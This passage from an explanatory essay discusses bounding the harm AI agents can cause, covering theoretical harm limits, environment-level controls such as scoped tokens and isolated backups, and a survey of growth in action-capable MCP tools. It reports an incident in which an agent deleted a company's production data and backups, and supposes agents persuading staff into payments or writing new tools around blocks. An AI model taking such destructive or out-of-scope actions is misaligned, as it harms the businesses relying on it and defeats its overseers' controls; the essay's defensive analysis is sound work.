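The paper also gives upper and lower limits on the counterfactual harm the agent expects to cause in the environment where it is grounded, if each outcome is either good or bad. The upper limit is the one already described for drug trials, which gave 20% for treatment 2. The lower limit is how much the agent's action lowers the probability of a good outcome compared with the default, or zero if it doesn't lower it. Both limits follow from the paper's definition of harm, but its printed formula uses the probability of a good outcome under the agent's action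 where it should use the probability of a bad one. Neither limit carries over to a new environment, where the probabilities may be different.

The theorems allow any causal model that fits the data, so they describe the worst case for an observer. Extra assumptions about how the environment works, or tests in several different environments, can narrow the possibilities. Examining the agent's internal workings may also help. But good behaviour in a staging environment can't by itself guarantee good behaviour in a live one, even if the agent understands the staging environment perfectly.

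### Limits built into the environment

If developers restrict what an agent's actions can do, they don't need to predict its behavior. At PocketOS, the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave it broad powers over the company's storage. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* points out that safety rules written into an agent's instructions aren't enforceable controls. A token without permission to delete live data can't be used to delete it, even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions.

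| Control | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate access for test and live systems | Damage to live data during testing | Mistakes when the agent has a real job on the live system |
| Spending cap | Money spent from one account | Contracts, refunds and other accounts |
| Backup the agent can't reach | Data lost since the last backup | Leaks, and disruption during the repair |
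| Waiting period before a deletion takes effect | Deletions that somebody notices in time | Deletions that nobody notices |
| Confirmation by a person | Actions the person recognises as harmful | Actions the person approves without checking |

These controls also make ρ easier to estimate. A developer can list everything the agent's credentials can reach and assume that the next action destroys all of it. For PocketOS, that list would have included the live database and every recent backup, so anyone who checked the token could have seen the danger before the agent started work. If the company had kept hourly backups in a separate account, the worst loss would have been about an hour of data plus the cost of the interruption. This estimate depends on the backups working, which staff can test by restoring one.

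The estimate covers only the resources on the list. An agent with no access to a bank account might still email an employee and persuade them to make a payment. A company can reduce this risk by removing the agent's access to email, but it then loses any useful work that required it.

The tools that agents use are becoming harder to restrict in this way. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers published for use with MCP between November 2024 and February 2026. Some tools only read or analyse information, while *action tools* change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

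Most of the action tools were for medium-stakes work, and relatively few were for high-stakes work. Finance was the main exception. The number of public MCP servers (programs that supply tools to agents) with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are only a rough guide to use because they don't show how often agents call a tool. The survey also doesn't include companies' private tools.

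Stein measures stakes by occupation, using a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. This is a reasonable way to classify thousands of tools, but it doesn't measure the worst thing each tool can do. Computer systems administration counts as medium-stakes work, for example, but it includes deleting storage volumes. A tool for a high-stakes occupation may also do only minor things, such as a medical tool that processes images but can't prescribe drugs. So we can't conclude from the small number of high-stakes tools that few agents can do serious damage in one action.

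General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a web browser or run any code it writes, make the worst case even harder to identify. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%. A payment tool has a fairly clear purpose, and a bank can cap the amount it transfers, but a browser can open a news site, a company's payroll system or a page that contains malware. Stein notes that having people review every risky use of such a tool would take a lot of work, and suggests requiring human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers.

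Agents also help write the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. If an agent can write and run its own tools, blocking a tool by name won't stop it from writing another that does the same thing. The restriction has to apply to the account or data itself, so that every tool the agent uses is subject to the same limit.
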